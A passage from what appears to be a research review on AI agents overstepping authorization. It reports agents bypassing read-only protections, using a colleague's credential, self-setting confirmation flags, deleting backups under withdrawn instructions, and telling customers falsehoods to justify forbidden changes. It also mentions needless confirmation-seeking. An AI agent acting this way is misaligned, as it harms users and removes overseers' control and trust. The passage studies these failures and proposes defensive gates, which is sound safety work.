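The experiments show that models set confirmation flags and that agents exceed their authorization, but we can only infer that training taught them to do so. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence explains part of its increase in harmful actions, which is consistent with that inference. A direct test would train one copy of a model with control over the confirmation and another copy without it, and none of these studies did this.

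Most cases have a simpler explanation. In Yao and colleagues' harmless task, the tool's description listed the flag and the user wanted the note deleted, so the model may just have filled in a required field. The agent that deleted the wrong virtual machines seems to have guessed what its user meant. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it didn't see agents pursuing their own goals in practice and classed cases like the credential search as overeager attempts to help.

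In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) examined changes that four older models made to simulated customer-service records. Before 26% of 227 forbidden changes, the models told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, but they did this before none of 667 allowed changes. This is harder to explain as filling in a form. It looks like an agent supplying its own justification, though the result doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

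### Agents that know about a refusal usually stop

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* gives evidence that agents have not learned to push past every refusal. If they had, telling them about one would make little difference. In one of the paper's experiments, agents prepared a change to a service and were instructed to make it only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or a condition changed. Some agents got no signal, some got a truthful notice, and others could check the status themselves.

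| Model | Went ahead without a signal | Went ahead after a notice | Went ahead when able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The three strongest models almost never continued after a notice, and they failed mainly by not checking the status. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and rarely went wrong, while Sonnet did so in only 12 and usually went ahead. Even Qwen's result partly reflects timing, because in 12 of its 15 failures it had sent the change before the notice could arrive. Fable's counts are smaller because they exclude runs that its provider refused to answer. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports that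 these refusals varied by task, so the remaining runs may not be typical.

An explicit rule also helps when the agent meets a technical barrier. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used a model to continue real coding sessions and simulate a read-only file that the agent needed to edit. With no stated rule, three agents got past the protection in 87% to 94% of runs, though an agent could reasonably have taken the barrier for a broken setting. When the project's instructions forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection. Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs, including one in which it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

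In a separate scenario, the agent's own credential failed while a colleague's was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of runs. The risk is probably higher than that, because some agents never came across the file.

Rules with exceptions may be weaker than plain prohibitions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still held withdrawn instructions. When the prompt explicitly forbade an action, the agents chose it in 12.9% of trials. Most of those failures involved deleting backups. The failure rate was 46.1% in that scenario and 4.6% in the other four scenarios with a rule. Only the backup rule had an exception, which allowed deletion with written approval from the head of information security. An agent might have treated the withdrawn instructions as that approval. But the withdrawn instructions in that scenario were also worded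 as taking precedence over other rules, so the exception may not be the cause.

A claim of permission in the prompt can also outweigh a refusal. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), every agent stopped when a server displayed a notice denying access. When the system prompt said that the owner had authorized the task, the most capable model tested went ahead, though Claude Code agents still stopped. Truthful notices take little effort to add and are evidently worthwhile, but other text can lead an agent to disregard them.

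### Keeping the decision outside the agent

The agent must not hold a credential that lets it perform the action without approval, such as the token the PocketOS agent found, or one that lets it give the approval itself. Manji recommends separate accounts for agents and a rule that counts only approvals from listed people. Separate accounts alone aren't enough on GitHub, because an account with permission to open a change can also approve other people's changes. With both in place, agents could still propose, review and merge changes.

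The settings that define the gate need the same protection. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that lets agents edit a user's project files freely but normally asks for confirmation before they write elsewhere in the home folder, because such a write could change their own permissions. Its most autonomous mode skips that prompt. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks changes to the agent's permission settings by default, but an administrator can enforce the limit more firmly by storing the settings where the agent's account cannot write.

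For irreversible actions, the gate should fail closed. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a strict version in which ordinary code refuses a call if the agent's identity is invalid or expired, or if the rules are unavailable. The same inputs always produce the same decision. In Yao and colleagues' test, Codex also failed closed when it ran with nobody present, refusing the deletion even on the server that accepted a flag from the model. Failing closed will sometimes stop legitimate work overnight, so operators need to approve predictable irreversible steps before they leave.

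A gate also has to distinguish an answer from an approval. Suppose an agent asks a customer why they want to cancel a booking, and the customer replies that they are ill. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), that reply fills in the missing reason but doesn't authorize the cancellation. The customer still has to confirm the exact cancellation separately.

When agents delegate, the gate should compare each call with the user's original request. Xu and colleagues found that this check reduced unauthorized actions in all six model set-ups they tested and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a list of permissions from agent to agent lowered completion by up to 36.3 points because it blocked work the user had asked for.

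Finally, developers can remove the reward for getting past a gate. In the earlier example, training could give a score of 1 for deleting the table after a real approval, 1 for stopping after a real refusal, and 0 for deleting it without approval. Asking would then average 0.95 after the penalty for waiting, and self-confirming would score 0 whenever the graders noticed it. Since a yes and a no would earn the same score, the agent would gain nothing by persuading the user to agree. It could still learn to ask about everything, and OpenAI already tests its models for seeking needless confirmation to avoid work. Training therefore needs to include tasks that the user has already authorized, in which an unnecessary question lowers the score.
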